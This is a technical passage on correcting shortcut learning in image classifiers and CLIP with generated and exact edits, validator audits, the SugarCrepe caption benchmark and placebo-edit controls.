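The number of false accepts, meaning faulty edits that pass validation, depends on the editor. InstructPix2Pix, an image generator that follows written instructions, redrew the object in 75% to 81% of Alavi's trial edits on birds and cars. A vision-language model checked the edits, but 38% to 81% of those it accepted had an altered object. Pasting the original object back in eliminated false accepts in these trials.

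Searching for edits that change the model's predictions makes false accepts more likely, because changing the core feature is an effective way to do that. Alavi trained a network to make such edits and still pass a validator based on CLIP. On the cat and dog images, the network painted over the animals with stripes. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that altered the core feature in those images, and 92% of those that did so in the bird images. A similar search over text rewrites started with longer hypotheses, and a second judge disputed the labels of that kind of rewrite most.

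An audit checks a random sample of the edits that the validator accepted. Alavi audits 50 edits of each type and drops the type if its false-accept rate could plausibly exceed 15%. If all 50 are correct, the upper limit of that rate, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 5.8%

Auditing raised worst-group accuracy from 85.6% to 98.2% on the photographs and from 60.8% to 71.3% on the cats and dogs. But these audits were easy because the program had access to the correct labels and the faulty edits were all of one type, which was included deliberately. Edits of this type always swapped the animal, and all 50 in the sample were wrong.

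Detecting rarer errors requires larger samples. A type of edit with three errors in 50 would pass this audit, although a false-accept rate of 5% ruined the model trained with only the background randomized. Ruling out an error rate above 3% requires at least 99 edits with no errors.

### Edits that leave the shortcut in place

An edit that protects the object can still fail to change the background. Suppose an editor tries to switch the background in half of the thousand bird pictures, but only 40% of the attempts succeed. The background then still matches the bird in 770 pictures, and the linear model's weight on the background falls from 2.9 to 1.2 instead of to zero.

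Alavi measured this problem with a procedure that compares pictures that are difficult for the model with pictures it classifies confidently. The procedure proposes shortcuts from the differences and uses an image generator to edit them. The edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the training images, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the true background. Some instructions were for other changes, such as adding a sailboat, so the latter figure understates the editor's ability. With handwritten instructions to swap the background, the editor succeeded 48% to 79% of the time. None of the three editors tested could reliably add or remove a watermark.

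The next table compares generated edits with exact ones for shortcuts found in the same way. The shortcut in Spawrious is the location. Each class has one usual location in the one-to-one version and two in the many-to-many version.

| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Generated edits | Exact edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 78.9% | 98.0% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 80.0% | 93.5% |
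| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 72.0% | 94.1% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one | 55.1% | 73.2% | – |
| Spawrious, many-to-many | 34.1% | 46.5% | – |
| CelebA | 44.8% | 42.8% | – |

Generated edits often fail, but they still helped on five of the six benchmarks. On the harder version of Spawrious, they even beat the methods that use group labels. Exact edits did much better where they were available. Some of the success on UrbanCars was accidental, because repainting the background often removed the stop sign or cow as well.

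The procedure failed on CelebA because sex is hard to edit without changing the rest of the person. In one run, it correctly proposed that the model was relying on whether the picture showed a man, but the audit rejected the edit because the hair color or the person's identity appeared to have changed in 11 of 33 samples. Only edits of beards and sports stadiums remained, and worst-group accuracy fell to 35.0%, compared with 43.5% for the same retraining without edits. Alavi suspects that the beard edits also disturbed the hair, but did not test this. In the other two runs, the audit rejected every proposed edit, which can prevent harm but left no working edit to retrain on, so the model stayed as it was.

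### Altered captions that give themselves away

A model can learn a new cue even from a correctly labeled edit. Such cues include the negation words that crowd workers inserted and the traces that image generators leave. The problem is particularly clear in models that match images with captions.

Vision-language models such as CLIP often confuse "a girl in white facing a man in black" with "a girl in black facing a man in white". To correct this, researchers have trained CLIP on altered captions labeled as wrong for the picture. Simple programs make these label-flipping edits by replacing a word, swapping two words or adding a negation. The resulting captions are often absurd, such as "the grass is eating the horse".

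*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed that the odd wording was enough to identify the altered captions. It used two text-only models, one to score a sentence's plausibility and one to check its grammar. On nine of ten existing test tasks, choosing the caption that one of these models scored higher beat the best of 17 CLIP models. CLIP could therefore do well on such tests by learning to reject strange sentences.

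SugarCrepe introduces a new test of the same name to remove this cue. ChatGPT wrote fluent altered captions, and people discarded those that still fitted the picture. For each remaining pair, the researchers calculated the difference between the two captions' scores for plausibility and for grammar. They then balanced the set so that every pair favoring the correct caption had a counterpart favoring the altered one by a similar amount. On the resulting 7,512 pairs, both text-only models performed at chance.

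The table shows CLIP's accuracy after fine-tuning with and without altered captions. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. SugarCrepe has no negated captions because the words "no" and "not" would reveal which captions are wrong, so the last row uses captions that add something to the scene.

| Altered captions used in training | Program-made test, without | Program-made test, with | SugarCrepe, without | SugarCrepe, with |
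|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced | 77.1% | 94.5% | 84.8% | 88.3% |
| Words swapped | 68.8% | 94.5% | 70.8% | 76.2% |
| Negation added | 61.2% | 99.5% | 85.6% | 85.8% |

Training with altered captions seemed to bring the model close to human accuracy on the program-generated tests. On SugarCrepe, the gains shrank to between 0.2 and 5.4 points, while people scored 99.5% on swapped words. Training on negated captions made the model almost perfect at rejecting them but no better at detecting swapped words, as one would expect if it had learned to reject any caption containing "no" or "not". Hsieh and colleagues attribute most of the apparent progress to such cues. They balanced SugarCrepe only for plausibility and grammar, so unmeasured cues could explain some of the remaining gain.

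A model trained this way may also learn to reject harmless rewordings, because every altered caption in its training data was wrong. Adding rewordings that keep the meaning, made by the same program and labeled as correct, would make traces of editing a less reliable sign that a caption is wrong. Testing on SugarCrepe would not reveal the problem, since all its altered captions are wrong too.

### Placebo edits and tests on every group

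A placebo edit performs the same operation as a real edit but keeps the shortcut's value, for example by replacing one lake with another. If this changes the model's score as much as replacing the lake with a forest does, the model is reacting to the editing and not to the kind of background. Xiao and colleagues used the same logic when they compared matching and random backgrounds.

Alavi first used slight changes in brightness and blur as the control. By that standard, 10 of 30 placebo edits appeared to reveal a shortcut. The model was unusually confident or unsure about the test pictures, so almost any large edit moved its score toward the middle. With placebo edits as the control, none of 64 further placebos passed the test, compared with 14 with the first control, and all 34 real edits still passed. Alavi chose the new control after seeing the first results, so it still needs a test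 planned in advance.

An audit can also support a guarantee about the trained model. Apart from allowances for sampling error, Alavi proves that

error on edited data ≤ error on ordinary data + c / (1 − δ̄)

where c is the share of accepted edits that change the model's prediction and δ̄ is the audit's upper limit on the false-accept rate. The division allows for the possibility that false accepts never change a prediction, which would make c too low for the correct edits. The audit has to use new samples that played no part in choosing the edits. On the photographs, the guaranteed error was 7.8% to 8.9%, and the measured error was 1.6% to 1.8%.

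The guarantee covers one edit at a time. In a simulation, a model got 32.5% of examples wrong when one shortcut was misleading, 28% when another was, and 100% when both were. Developers therefore also need to test every combination of shortcut values, including those that seem easy. When Alavi skipped the audit on the photographs, the model scored 91.3% on pictures in which both cues were misleading but 85.6% on those in which neither was.

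Even worst-group accuracy can improve while a model relies less on the core feature. In another experiment, Alavi applied randomly chosen edits from a collection that included bird swaps, which left about 1.7% of the edited pictures with wrong labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 66.5% to 76.3%, but the share of bird-swapped test pictures that the model classified according to the bird fell from 58.8% to 45.8%.
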